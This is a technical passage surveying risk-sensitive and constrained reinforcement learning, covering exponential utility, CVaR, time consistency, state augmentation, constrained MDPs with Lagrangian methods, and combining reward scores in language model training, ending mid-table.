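Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that dynamic programming on the original states can optimise a score of the return distribution in every environment only if the score ranks distributions as the mean or an exponential utility does. The result applies to undiscounted tasks of fixed length and to scores that change only slightly when the distribution does.

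Their proof rests on two properties. The first is von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which the agent needs because it chooses an action separately in each possible next state. A continuous score that satisfies this axiom ranks distributions by the expected value of some utility function u. The second is that adding the same amount to every outcome must not reverse the order of two distributions, because the agent chooses without knowing its past reward. Then u(x + c) must rank distributions exactly as u(x) does, so it must equal a·u(x) + b, where a and b depend only on c. Differentiating gives u′(x + c) = a·u′(x), so the slope changes by the same factor over every interval of length c. Only constant and exponential slopes do this, so u is linear or exponential.

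The result also covers distributional reinforcement learning, in which the agent estimates the whole distribution of future returns from each state instead of its mean. The result still applies because this distribution describes only the future, and the agent lacks information about the past and about other branches.

Evaluating a fixed policy is easier than finding the best one. The mean square of the return, for example, follows from

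E[(r + G′)²] = E[r²] + 2E[rG′] + E[G′²]

so an algorithm that tracks means and mean squares together can compute a policy's variance exactly. It can't in general find the policy with the best trade-off between mean and variance in the same way, because the best choice in one state depends on the returns from others.

### What discounting changes

With discounting, the exponential splits differently:

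e^(λ(r + γG′)) = e^(λr) · e^((λγ)G′)

After one step the agent faces the same kind of problem with λγ in place of λ, after two steps with λγ², and so on. It becomes less cautious over time because later gambles are discounted more. With λ = −0.5 and γ = 0.9, an agent offered the gamble of +1.5 or −1 at every step refuses four times and accepts from the fifth step on. Marthe and colleagues credit Chung and Sobel (1987) with a dynamic programming method for this case, which uses a different utility at each step. The resulting policy depends on time, so it is not stationary.

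In a finite problem where each state has a single best action for a risk-neutral agent, a cautious agent that maximizes an exponential utility of the discounted return eventually takes exactly those actions. This utility therefore doesn't keep an agent equally cautious throughout a long task. In *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*, Luo and Delage (2026) list only the mean, the worst case and the best case as criteria for the total discounted return that don't need a history-dependent policy.

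### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes, with α taking the place of the utility function. It equals the mean at α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α approaches 0. For the even chance of 11 or nothing, the worst half of outcomes is all zeros, so the CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0. The worst 90% contains zeros with probability 0.5 and elevens with probability 0.4, so the CVaR at α = 0.9 is (0.4 × 11)/0.9, or about 4.89. An agent that maximises CVaR takes the certain 5 unless α is above 11/12.

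CVaR is also the solution of a small optimisation problem over a threshold y:

CVaR = the maximum, over y, of y − (1/α)·E[shortfall of G below y]

The shortfall is y − G when the return is below y and zero otherwise. Raising y slightly raises the first term by the same amount and the subtracted term by that amount times P(G < y)/α. The expression therefore increases until a fraction α of outcomes lies below y, and then decreases. At the best y, it equals y minus the average gap between y and the worst fraction α of outcomes, which is the average of those outcomes. In the example with α = 0.9, the best y is 11 and the expression is 11 − 5.5/0.9, again 4.89.

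The best threshold is the value at risk, the cut-off between the worst fraction of outcomes and the rest. Used alone as a criterion, the value at risk does not reflect how bad the outcomes beyond the cut-off are. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, compare a certain loss of 0.5 with an even chance of losing 2 or nothing. At the 50% level, the value at risk is 0.5 for the certain loss and 0 for the gamble, so minimising it selects the gamble. CVaR is 0.5 for the certain loss and 2 for the gamble, so minimising CVaR selects the certain loss.

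CVaR isn't an expected utility, but unlike a concave SER objective, it never requires a random policy. For a fixed y, choosing between two policies by coin toss gives the average of their scores. The maximum of that average over y is the CVaR of the coin toss, and it can't exceed the CVaR of the better policy.

### A threshold as part of the starting state

The order of the two maximisations in the formula doesn't matter, so the search for the best policy can be split into two nested searches. Bäuerle and Ott first find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall below a fixed y, then choose the best y. For a fixed y, this objective is an expected utility of the return, so it is enough to augment the state with one number, the amount the agent still has to earn to reach y. With discounting, the agent also divides this number by γ after each step. If γ is 0.5 and the agent earns 4 towards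 a threshold of 10, the remaining 6 becomes 12, because a reward at the next step is worth half as much as one now.

The outer search can be slow. For a single policy the expression is concave in y, but the best policy changes with y, so the maximum over policies can have several peaks as y varies. Bäuerle and Ott show that the slope of this maximum has a known bound, so a sufficiently fine search over y will come close to the highest peak.

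They illustrate the method with a gambler who has 5 units and plays five games, each with an 80% chance of winning the amount staked. Someone who maximises expected capital stakes everything each time and finishes with 160 or, about two times in three, with nothing. Bäuerle and Ott simulated each policy 100,000 times and averaged the worst outcomes:

| Worst fraction averaged | Always stake everything | Policy optimised for that fraction | Never bet |
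|---|---|---|---|
| 0.877 | 36.91 | 36.91 | 5.00 |
| 0.508 | 0.00 | 12.31 | 5.00 |
| 0.255 | 0.00 | 7.36 | 5.00 |
| 0.025 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The same method works for a wider family, the optimised certainty equivalents, which Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) use as the general measure of risk in their overview, *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*. These have the form

the maximum, over b, of b + E[v(G − b)]

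The expression becomes CVaR when v(x) is x/α below zero and 0 above it. The algebra also works for v(x) = x − kx², where the best b is the mean return and the expression becomes the mean minus k times the variance. An agent can therefore find the best policy for a variance penalty by solving one expected-utility problem for each b, even though no scalar reward reproduces the whole ranking of policies.

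Several papers from 2025 and 2026 build on this division into two searches. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) applies it to learning from recorded data. It includes a four-step problem in which every policy without memory has a CVaR of 0.5 and a policy that remembers one earlier state does better. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) also adds the accumulated cost to the state and solves the resulting problem for each value of an outer parameter. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rewards estimated from human feedback.

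Spectral risk measures are weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels, so the outer search must find a function instead of a single threshold. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) reports that earlier work relied on global optimisation to find this function, while Moghimi and Ku (2025) compute it in closed form.

### A plan the agent later abandons

An agent that maximises CVaR can choose a plan at the start and prefer a different one partway through. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) shows this with two decisions and α = 0.1. At A, the agent can quit and receive −4, or go on. If it goes on, it receives 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise reaches B. At B, it can stop and receive 0, or gamble and receive 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

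| Plan | Outcomes seen from A | CVaR at A | CVaR at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go on, and stop at B | 2 (90%), 0 (10%) | 0 | 0 |
| Go on, and gamble at B | 2 (90%), 1 (9%), −2 (1%) | 0.7 | −2 |

Gambling at B is the better plan when evaluated from A. The outcomes that pass through B are the worst 10%, so the CVaR at A is the average return after B, which is 0.7 if the agent gambles. But if the agent recalculates the CVaR at B with α = 0.1, it considers only the worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes, so it chooses to stop.

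The second plan violates the usual definition of time consistency, which *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) states for costs. If two plans cost the same now, and the first is at least as good from the next step onward, whatever happens, then time consistency requires the first to be at least as good today. Here, stopping is better at B and makes no difference elsewhere, but it is worse at A.

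Gagne and Dayan compare three ways for the agent to proceed. It can recalculate at every state with the same α, as above, which they call fixed CVaR. It can commit to the plan that was best at the start, which amounts to raising α from 0.1 to 1 on arrival at B. Or it can use nested CVaR, which applies the measure to one step at a time:

V(s) = the maximum, over actions a, of CVaR[r + γV(s′)]

A nested measure has its own Bellman equation, so the best policy is stationary and deterministic on the original states. But the measure's value is a worst case of worst cases, which is hard to interpret and can be extremely pessimistic. Gagne and Dayan extend the example so that an agent at B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending with −5, whichever action it takes. From A the chance is 1 in 10,000. Nested CVaR still gives B a value of −5, because the −5 falls in the worst tenth at each step leading to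 it. The agent therefore quits at A for a certain loss of 4 and gives up a 90% chance of winning 2.

The three approaches also differ in a small grid world with a goal worth 3 on the right, an exit worth −2 on the left and lava worth −15 along the bottom. Each move may push the agent down a row, and moves to the right are twice as likely to do so. At α = 0.18, the committed agent heads for the goal from every square, even just above the lava. The agent that recalculates starts towards the goal but turns back if it slips down a row. The nested agent heads for the exit from its first move.

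Commitment gives the best result by the designer's criterion. In the first example, recalculating lowers the CVaR at A from 0.7 to 0. But a committed agent takes more risk after a bad start, which a supervisor who arrives at that moment may find hard to accept. Bäuerle and Ott add that the inconsistency depends on what the agent holds fixed. If it fixes the threshold instead of α, it never changes its plan. With a threshold of 1, the expected shortfall at B is 1 for stopping and 0.3 for gambling, so gambling is best both before and after the agent reaches B.

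*Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) cites a related result by Godin (2016) that, under technical conditions, CVaR fixed at the start is consistent with a CVaR whose level varies over time. The right sequence of levels is hard to derive, so the paper instead compares a committed trading strategy with a nested one. Time consistency alone is a weak reason to prefer a policy. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) constructs nested risk measures that make a given policy time consistent. The main condition is, roughly, that any alternative has some chance of incurring at least as high a cost at the next step.

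### Learning the whole distribution of returns

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) combines distributional learning with accumulated reward. For each augmented state and action, the method stores the distribution of future returns. It adds the accumulated reward to every possible return, scores the resulting distribution with the chosen objective and picks the action with the highest score. The accumulated reward can start at different values. If it starts at −y, a final total below zero means that the agent has missed a target of y, so a single set of learned distributions can serve many thresholds.

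For this to work, the objective must be indifferent to mixtures, meaning that if one policy is at least as good as another from every starting point, it is also at least as good from a random one. The objective must also be indifferent to γ, meaning that multiplying all outcomes by the discount factor doesn't reverse a preference. For endless tasks, the proof also requires a limit on how fast the objective can change as returns change.

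| Objective | Fixed length, no discounting | Fixed length, discounting | Endless, discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small average distance from a target | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CVaR, with the best starting total | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small average squared distance from a target | Yes | Yes | No guarantee |
| Probability of exceeding a threshold | Yes | Yes | Can fail |
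| Exponential utility | Yes | No guarantee | No guarantee |

Suppose an agent can finish now with a reward of 1 or wait and receive nothing, and its score is 1 if the discounted return is above zero and 0 otherwise. Waiting one more step never lowers the score as long as the agent eventually finishes. The algorithm can therefore fail for thresholds by choosing to wait at every step, so that the agent never finishes.

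Without discounting, the exponential utility does not require tracking accumulated reward. It works poorly with discounting because rescaling the total by 1/γ at each step also rescales the agent's attitude to risk. Bäuerle and Rieder's augmented state avoids this change in risk attitude by recording the current discount weight separately.

The algorithm can't optimize some objectives even in tasks of fixed length. Suppose the designer wants the return to be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and scores a policy by how far its return distribution is from that target. Always returning 0 and always returning 1 are equally far from the target, but choosing between them with a fair coin matches it exactly, so the objective isn't indifferent to mixtures. CVaR isn't indifferent to mixtures either if the algorithm applies it directly at every state, which is why the threshold in the table must be chosen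 at the start.

Most of the gain comes from the accumulated reward rather than the distributions. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent on the augmented state, with suitable telescoping rewards, can optimise any expected utility that meets their conditions. The distributions allow the agent to optimise some unusual objectives as well, such as one that treats every nonzero chance of a negative total as equally unacceptable. The designer can also set α after training, because the agent can use the distributions to estimate the best starting total for each α.

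The experiments use DηN, a neural network that receives the accumulated reward as an extra input and predicts quantiles of the return. In a four-by-four grid, the agent could go to a safe cell with a reward of 1 or to a cell with a reward of 3, which was next to cells that gave −2 half the time. The agent chose the safe cell when α was small and took the risk more often as α rose. In some runs it earned nothing, which is a mistake at any α. Ávila Pires and colleagues trace this to errors in the estimated starting total, which could make all actions look equally good. The agent then moved at random while its remaining target grew by a factor of 1/γ per step, until no action could reach it.

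They also trained a risk-seeking version that maximises the average of the best outcomes. This objective suits searches where failed attempts carry no penalty, such as when a language model gets several tries at a problem. In another grid, three risky cells in a row each gave a reward of either 1.5 or 0, while the safest routes gave about 3 in total. When the agent maximised the average of the best 10% of outcomes or a smaller fraction, it took the riskiest route and reached the maximum of about 4.5 in roughly one run in eight. After one failed draw it could no longer reach its threshold, so all actions were equally good under its objective and it moved at random.

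### Aiming at a target

Some tasks require a specific amount of reward rather than as much as possible. Ávila Pires and colleagues give the example of an agent that should collect three apples. Each apple adds 1 to a total that starts at −3, and the score is the negative of the final total's distance from zero. The best policy is therefore to collect three apples and leave the rest. If the same agent starts at −2, it collects two.

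Another example is homeostasis, an animal's tendency to keep quantities such as energy near a set level. Penalising deviations from that level in both directions would make a well-fed animal try to become hungrier. Penalising only the deficit avoids this.

An agent that maximises its probability of reaching a target is sometimes cautious and sometimes bold. Suppose the target is 6 and the agent can take a certain 5 or an even chance of 11 or nothing. If its total so far is 0, it gambles, because 5 isn't enough, but if its total is 1, it takes the 5. Such an agent is boldest when it is behind, and it values a near miss no more than a large shortfall. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) uses problems of this kind to optimise the value at risk. It adds the remaining goal to the state and minimises the probability of missing it.

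In a deterministic grid where one cell gave a reward of 2 and another gave −1, a trained DηN agent could produce requested returns between −8 and 7. For each of the eight returns tested, its average error over 30 training runs was at most 0.15. In a second grid with γ = 0.5 and only a positive reward, it produced smaller returns by waiting until discounting had reduced the reward to the requested value.

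The agent did less well when it had to meet a target quickly. Ávila Pires and colleagues penalized it 1 per step and 50 for each unit of return below a required amount. When it had to earn at least 1, it took 11.6 steps on average, although the best policy needs at most 8. When the requirement was loose enough to allow a low-return three-step shortcut, it averaged 3.4 steps. Raising the penalty from 50 to 500 should hardly have affected the best behaviour, but the average rose to 6.0 because the larger penalty magnified small errors in the predicted returns.

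The hardest test was the video game Pong, in which each point is worth 1 to the player who scores it and −1 to the other. The agent had to reach a requested discounted score in episodes of 25 seconds. Over 12 training runs, it achieved the following:

| Requested score | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 2.26 | 1.90 | 0.88 | −0.23 | −1.03 | −2.06 | −3.97 |
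| Average error | 1.74 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that the agent did not reach a discounted score of 4 because it had too few examples of high scores. It is also unclear whether any player could reach that score in 25 seconds. They kept the episodes short because of discounting. With γ = 0.997 and 15 actions per second, a point scored after 25 seconds counts for 0.32, and one scored after a minute counts for 0.07, too little to correct an earlier error.

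Ávila Pires and colleagues could not reproduce the Pong results without also reusing each recorded sequence of play with different starting totals. Kim and colleagues reused data in a similar way for AETDICE.

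## Constraints, thresholds and strict priorities

Some quantities matter only up to a limit. A delivery robot should make as many deliveries as it can while keeping collisions rare. The usual model for such tasks is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which has one reward to maximise and a limit on each of the other expected totals. With a single cost, the problem is

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

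Both expectations are averages over trajectories, so a CMDP is a case of SER. Its aggregator equals the average reward if the average cost is at most d, and minus infinity otherwise. This aggregator is concave, because any mixture of two policies that meet the limit also meets it. As in other discounted SER problems, a stationary policy is enough, but it may have to choose actions at random. If some policy meets the limit, a linear program over occupancy measures can find the best such policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post by Csaba Szepesvári, credits these results to Altman's textbook *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999).

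### Average, strict and probability limits

Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action, with reward 1 and cost 0, and a risky action, with reward 10 and cost 1. The average cost must be at most 0.3. If the agent takes the risky action with probability p, its average reward is 1 + 9p and its average cost is p, so the best policy takes the risky action 30% of the time and has an average reward of 3.7. The only deterministic policy within the limit always takes the safe action and has a reward of 1.

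The best policy meets the average limit, but 30% of its runs cost 1, more than three times the limit. If every run must cost at most 0.3, only the safe action remains, and the agent earns 1. The designer can also limit the probability that a run's cost exceeds some level. If at most 5% of runs may cost more than 0.3, the agent can take the risky action 5% of the time and earn 1.45 on average.

A strict limit reduces reward less when the agent can divide the allowed cost among several choices. Suppose the agent faces the same choice ten times per run, and the limit on total cost is 3.

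| Limit | A best policy | Average reward | Runs that cost more than 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 3 | Risky with probability 0.3 at each step | 37 | 35% |
| Every run costs at most 3 | Risky exactly three times | 37 | 0% |
| At most 5% of runs cost more than 3 | Risky three times in 95% of runs and ten times in the rest | 40.15 | 5% |

The strict limit loses nothing here because the agent can keep count of its costs. The probability limit allows the highest reward, but it gives the agent no reason to hold back in a run that will exceed 3 anyway, so those runs cost 10. Limiting the average cost of the worst 5% of runs to 3 (a CVaR limit) would prevent this.

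To meet a strict limit or a probability limit, an agent generally needs its accumulated cost in the state. *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes* shows that when a limit must hold with probability 1, the problem becomes an ordinary decision process that dynamic programming can solve. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) handles average, probability and CVaR limits by adding the accumulated cost to the state and reducing the reward when the cost exceeds the limit. A strict limit may be impossible to meet, since no policy can rule out crashes, for example, if every action has even a tiny chance of causing one.

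### How much randomness an average limit requires

A policy for an average limit needs very little randomness. The linear program has one equation per state, which matches visits to arrivals, and one condition per limit. It always has an optimal solution at a corner of the allowed region, where there are at most as many nonzero entries as equations and conditions combined. Every state the agent visits needs at least one nonzero entry, for the action it takes there, so with K limits at most K entries are left for second choices. An agent with a thousand states and one limit can therefore take a fixed action in each of 999 states and randomize between two actions in the other.

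Altman's textbook covers the number of randomisations in the discounted case. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) credits Feinberg and Shwartz (1996) with showing that, with one limit, at most one state needs a random choice between two actions. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves the bound of K states for long-run averages, if every deterministic policy eventually settles into a single group of recurring states. It also proves that, with one limit, a round-robin policy without randomness is optimal. In the example, an agent that works forever could take the risky action in three of every ten steps.

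The agent can also toss its coin before the run starts. According to *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012), a problem that eventually ends and has W limits has an optimal solution that picks once, at random, among W + 1 deterministic policies, each differing from the next in a single state. In the ten-step example, the agent could take the risky action at every step in 30% of runs and never in the others. This meets the average limit just as well as tossing at every step, but each run with the risky action now costs 10.

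If the designer rules out both randomness and memory, it can be hard even to find out whether any policy meets the limits. Szepesvári explains Feinberg's (2000) proof of this, a reduction from the known hard problem of finding a tour of a network that visits every node once and returns to the start. If the agent receives 1 each time it leaves the start, a full tour of N nodes produces the return 1/(1 − γᴺ), and no shorter loop does. An upper and a lower limit can together require exactly this return. A deterministic policy that meets both is therefore a tour, so finding out whether one exists is NP-hard.

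### A penalty that ties the best policy with the others

The most common way to train an agent under a limit is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a penalty. For the one-choice example, the agent maximises

E[reward] − λ·(E[cost] − 0.3)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a price per unit of cost. If λ is below 9, the agent should always take the risky action, and if λ is above 9 it should always play safe. At exactly 9 the score is

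1 + 9p − 9(p − 0.3) = 3.7

for every p. The right price thus reveals how much the best policy earns, but not which policy that is. Always taking the risky action also scores 3.7, although its average cost is 1.

In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove that with the right weights on the constraints, every policy that solves the constrained problem also maximises the penalised score, but other policies may maximise it too. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing each available move with probability 1/2 solves the task. But if both weights are below 1, the agent maximises its score by returning to the base whenever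 it can. If one weight is above 1 and higher than the other, the agent maximises its score by staying in that region forever. If both weights are 1, all policies score the same.

In practice the right penalty per unit of cost is unknown, so training adjusts it. After each round, the penalty changes by η·(cost − 0.3), where η is a step size, but it never falls below zero. The next table uses η = 1 and assumes that the agent always finds the best policy for the current penalty.

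| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 8.95 | 9.65 | 9.35 | 9.05 | 8.75 | 9.45 | 9.15 | 8.85 | 9.55 | 9.25 |
| Action | Risky | Safe | Safe | Safe | Risky | Safe | Safe | Risky | Safe | Safe |

In round 11 the multiplier returns to 8.95 and the cycle repeats. The agent takes the risky action in three rounds out of ten and earns the optimal average of 3.7. But if training stops after any round, the resulting policy either always takes the safe action or always breaks the limit.

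Szepesvári argues that the relative speed of the updates to the policy and the Lagrange multiplier matters. In his simulation, with one state and two actions, the policy settled at the right mixture when the multiplier changed faster than the policy. When the policy changed faster, as in nearly all the papers he knew that used two speeds, it kept swinging between the extremes. Even with the faster multiplier, the method oscillated and converged slowly, and he had not seen a complete proof that it works.

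Another remedy, the augmented Lagrangian, adds a penalty on the squared violation. In the example, near the best policy and with a Lagrange multiplier of 9, the score becomes 3.7 − k(p − 0.3)² for some positive k, which is highest only at p = 0.3. Maximizing this score can select the mixture because the score is no longer the expected sum of a fixed reward. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that the multiplier oscillates less with this method than with the standard one.

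### Putting the price into the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use the swings in the Lagrange multiplier instead of suppressing them. They add the multiplier to the state and train the agent to act well at every value of it. After deployment, the multiplier keeps changing in response to how well the agent is meeting the constraints, so the agent keeps switching between policies, as in the table.

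The long-run averages then provably meet the limits with probability 1, and the expected long-run reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B bounds how far the cost at any step can be from its limit. In the example B is 0.7, so for η = 1 the expected loss is at most 0.245. The proof assumes that some policy stays strictly within every limit, and that each round gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's average.

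The Lagrange multiplier acts as memory because it adds up past violations. Like the accumulated reward that agents need under ESR, it has the practical drawback that someone has to keep measuring the constrained quantities after deployment. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tested the method on an agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. The agent met all four requirements in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

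Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, add the accumulated violation z to the state. They also add Φ(z) − Φ(z′) to each step's reward, where z′ is the accumulated violation after the step. Φ is zero while the agent is within its limit, then rises quadratically, then linearly, so the penalty for each further unit of violation grows with z up to a maximum. Because Φ is fixed, the agent learns from a fixed reward function, whereas an ordinary multiplier changes the reward during training. Yu and colleagues prove that with high probability the total violation after T steps grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so the violation per step shrinks towards zero. They contrast this with earlier work by Sootla and colleagues, which aims for strict limits by applying an infinite penalty once the agent exceeds them.

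### Strict priority and "good enough"

Strict priority, or lexicographic order, compares policies on the first objective and uses the second only to break ties. This ordering violates the continuity axiom. If a single policy is best for the first objective, the second has no influence. With cost first, the agent in the example always chooses the safe action, even if the risky action has a reward of a million and a cost of one millionth. Exact ties are rare when objectives vary continuously, and rarer still when values are learned, because noise gives even actions of equal cost slightly different estimates. A strict rule then chooses between those actions based on the noise.

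Thresholds give lower-priority objectives more influence. In thresholded lexicographic ordering, which Dornheim builds on, the agent caps each constrained value Qᵢ at its threshold tᵢ, giving min(Qᵢ, tᵢ), and compares the results in order of priority. Values at or above the threshold count as equal, so the next objective decides between them. This can select outcomes that no weighted sum selects. For the three-step taxi, a threshold of one ride in A turns (3, 0) into (1, 0) and leaves (1, 1) and (0, 2) unchanged, so the agent chooses the balanced trip, (1, 1).

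Dornheim notes that the method applies only if the task has a fixed end and the constrained rewards arrive at the end. The taxi example shows how the method can fail otherwise. After one ride in A, with two steps left, the taxi has already met its threshold. But its estimates cover only future rewards, so it stays in A to meet the threshold again and never serves B. Adding the rewards accumulated so far to the state would fix this.

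A threshold also makes the ranking of policies discontinuous. Skalse and Abate define two such rankings. ConSat places all policies that meet the limit above those that miss it. It ranks those that meet the limit by reward, and the rest by how close they come to it. MaxSat ranks policies by how many thresholds they meet. The table compares the two rankings on the one-choice example, with thresholds of 0.3 for cost and 3.7 for reward.

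| Share of risky choices | Average reward | CMDP score | ConSat rank | Thresholds met (MaxSat) | Score at price 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3.7 |
| 30% | 3.7 | 3.7 | 1 | 2 | 3.7 |
| 31% | 3.79 | Minus infinity | 3 | 1 | 3.7 |
| 100% | 10 | Minus infinity | 4 | 1 | 3.7 |

The policies with costs of 30% and 31% behave almost identically, but ConSat ranks the 31% policy below one that earns a reward of only 1. An agent could hardly distinguish the 30% and 31% policies from experience, because it would need about 8,400 runs to reduce the standard error of its cost estimate to half a percentage point.

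ConSat at least gives an agent just outside the limit a reason to move towards it. Under MaxSat, the policy with 31% ties with the one that always takes the risk, so an agent that can't quite reach a threshold gains nothing by staying close. A plain CMDP score has the same problem, since it is minus infinity for every policy outside the limit. A score with a fixed penalty changes smoothly, but at the penalty weight that makes the best policy optimal, all of these policies score the same.

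### How often trained agents meet their limits

Lagrangian methods often violate their constraints during training. *TraCeS* (2025) acknowledges that its method, like others of this kind, aims for eventual compliance and doesn't guarantee zero violations before then. One cause is the time the multiplier takes to grow large enough to deter the risky action. If the multiplier in the example starts at 0 and η is 1, the agent takes the risky action for 13 rounds before the multiplier passes 9. With η = 0.1, it does so for 129 rounds. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise warns that adjusting the multiplier too slowly leads to violations.

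*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treats this as a control problem. The standard Lagrange multiplier depends only on the sum of past violations, so the paper adds terms for the current violation and its rate of change. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also estimates outside disturbances and gradually tightens the limit, starting from the agent's initial constraint cost. It compares the three methods on two simulated car tasks, with four learning algorithms each.

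| Method | Share of training spent over the limit |
|---|---|
| Standard Lagrangian | 55–81% |
| Stooke and colleagues | 45–73% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 29–71% |

These violation rates overstate the problem, because the best policy usually lies exactly on the limit. In the one-choice example, the best policy's average cost over 100 runs exceeds the limit of 0.3 about 45% of the time. The size of the violations is more informative than their frequency. With PPO on the harder car task, the average violation fell from 31 under the standard method to 12 under the method of Zhang and colleagues.

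Violations continue after training. In a simulated swimming task, Zhang and colleagues found that two algorithms had final violation rates of 28% and 38% with the method of Stooke and colleagues, and 14% and 12% with Zhang's method. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), which presents test problems from operations research, found that Lagrangian methods that learn from stored past experience can differ between training and evaluation, both in performance and in whether they meet their limits. Methods that learn only from current experience and restrict each policy update, such as constrained policy optimisation (CPO), met the limits more reliably.

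More cautious updates can prevent most violations during training. In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the method that updates the policy and the Lagrange multiplier together exceeded its limits significantly, while CPO and RL-SGF, the paper's own method, stayed safe. With 10 episodes per estimate, fewer than 0.4% of RL-SGF's policies broke the limit, and with 400 episodes none did. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a network to set a separate multiplier for each state, and reports fewer training violations than standard Lagrangian methods on eight tasks. The studies use different tasks and count violations differently, so their percentages aren't comparable.

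An agent can also keep correcting itself after training. The method in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) keeps the agent's network fixed, multiplies each action's probability by e^(−λ × predicted cost), and updates λ after every episode. In the one-choice example, an agent that starts with equal probabilities would take the risky action 30% of the time at λ = 0.85, so this gradual correction can settle on a mixture. In five simulated environments, the correction lowered the average cost per episode, but the final return was also lower in four of them. Kwon and colleagues state that the method doesn't guarantee the agent will stay within its budget. It predicts only the cost of the next step, and λ starts at zero, so the first episode gets no correction.

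### Is an average limit a safety guarantee?

If costs are never negative, a limit on their average also limits the probability of a high-cost run. For example, if the average is at most 0.3, a run costs 100 or more with probability at most 0.3/100, or 0.3%. The guarantee is more direct if the designer assigns a cost of 1 to any run with an accident and 0 to the rest, because the average cost is then the probability of an accident. This may be all the safety that a company insuring thousands of identical robots needs.

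But the guarantee covers all runs taken together, and the agent can distribute the risk unevenly among them. Suppose half of all runs start in a state where only the safe action is available. The limit of 0.3 then allows the agent to take the risky action 60% of the time in the other half. People who meet the agent in those runs face twice the average risk, because people in the other runs face none. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) identifies a related defect. With limits on expected frequencies, the only optimal policy can violate Bellman's principle of optimality, which requires the rest of a plan to remain optimal from every state the agent reaches. Limits on each sample path don't have this problem.

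An agent can also delay its violations. Yu and colleagues note that a limit on discounted cost need not enforce the same limit on the long-run average. Suppose the agent faces the one-choice example at every step forever, with γ = 0.9 and a discounted cost limit of 3, equivalent to a steady 0.3 per step. It can take the safe action for 12 steps and the risky action at every step after that, for a discounted cost of about 2.8. This policy meets the limit, but its long-run average cost is 1 per step.

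## Combining several scores when training language models

People who train a language model usually want each answer to be helpful to the user, harmless to others, factually correct and reasonable in length. The prompt is the starting state, each token (a word or part of one) is an action, and the complete answer is a trajectory. The answer's scores usually arrive together at the end and form the return vector. If training combines each answer's scores into one number and maximises the average of that number, the objective is ESR, whatever function combines them.

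Optimizing ESR generally requires the state to include the reward accumulated so far. A language model writing a single answer doesn't need this addition, because it receives no reward until the end and can read everything it has written. If a conversation is scored after every turn and the objective is a nonlinear function of the total scores, the best reply depends on earlier scores, which the model would have to infer from the text.

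Most training also includes a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀. The objective is

E[u(x, y)] − γ·KL(π, π₀)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, u the combined score and γ the strength of the penalty (not a discount factor here). KL divergence measures how far the new distribution of answers is from the old one. The best policy makes each answer's probability proportional to π₀(y | x)·e^(u/γ), so it is random even under ESR. The size of u therefore matters as well as the order in which it ranks answers.

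### How a sum lets one score pay for another

The scores often come from reward models, which are networks trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers an answer with reward r to one with reward r′ is σ(r − r′), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) compares two answers by how often people would prefer them to a reference answer on each of two properties.

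| Answer | Preferred on the first property | Preferred on the second | Sum of rewards above the reference | Chance of being good on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 81% |
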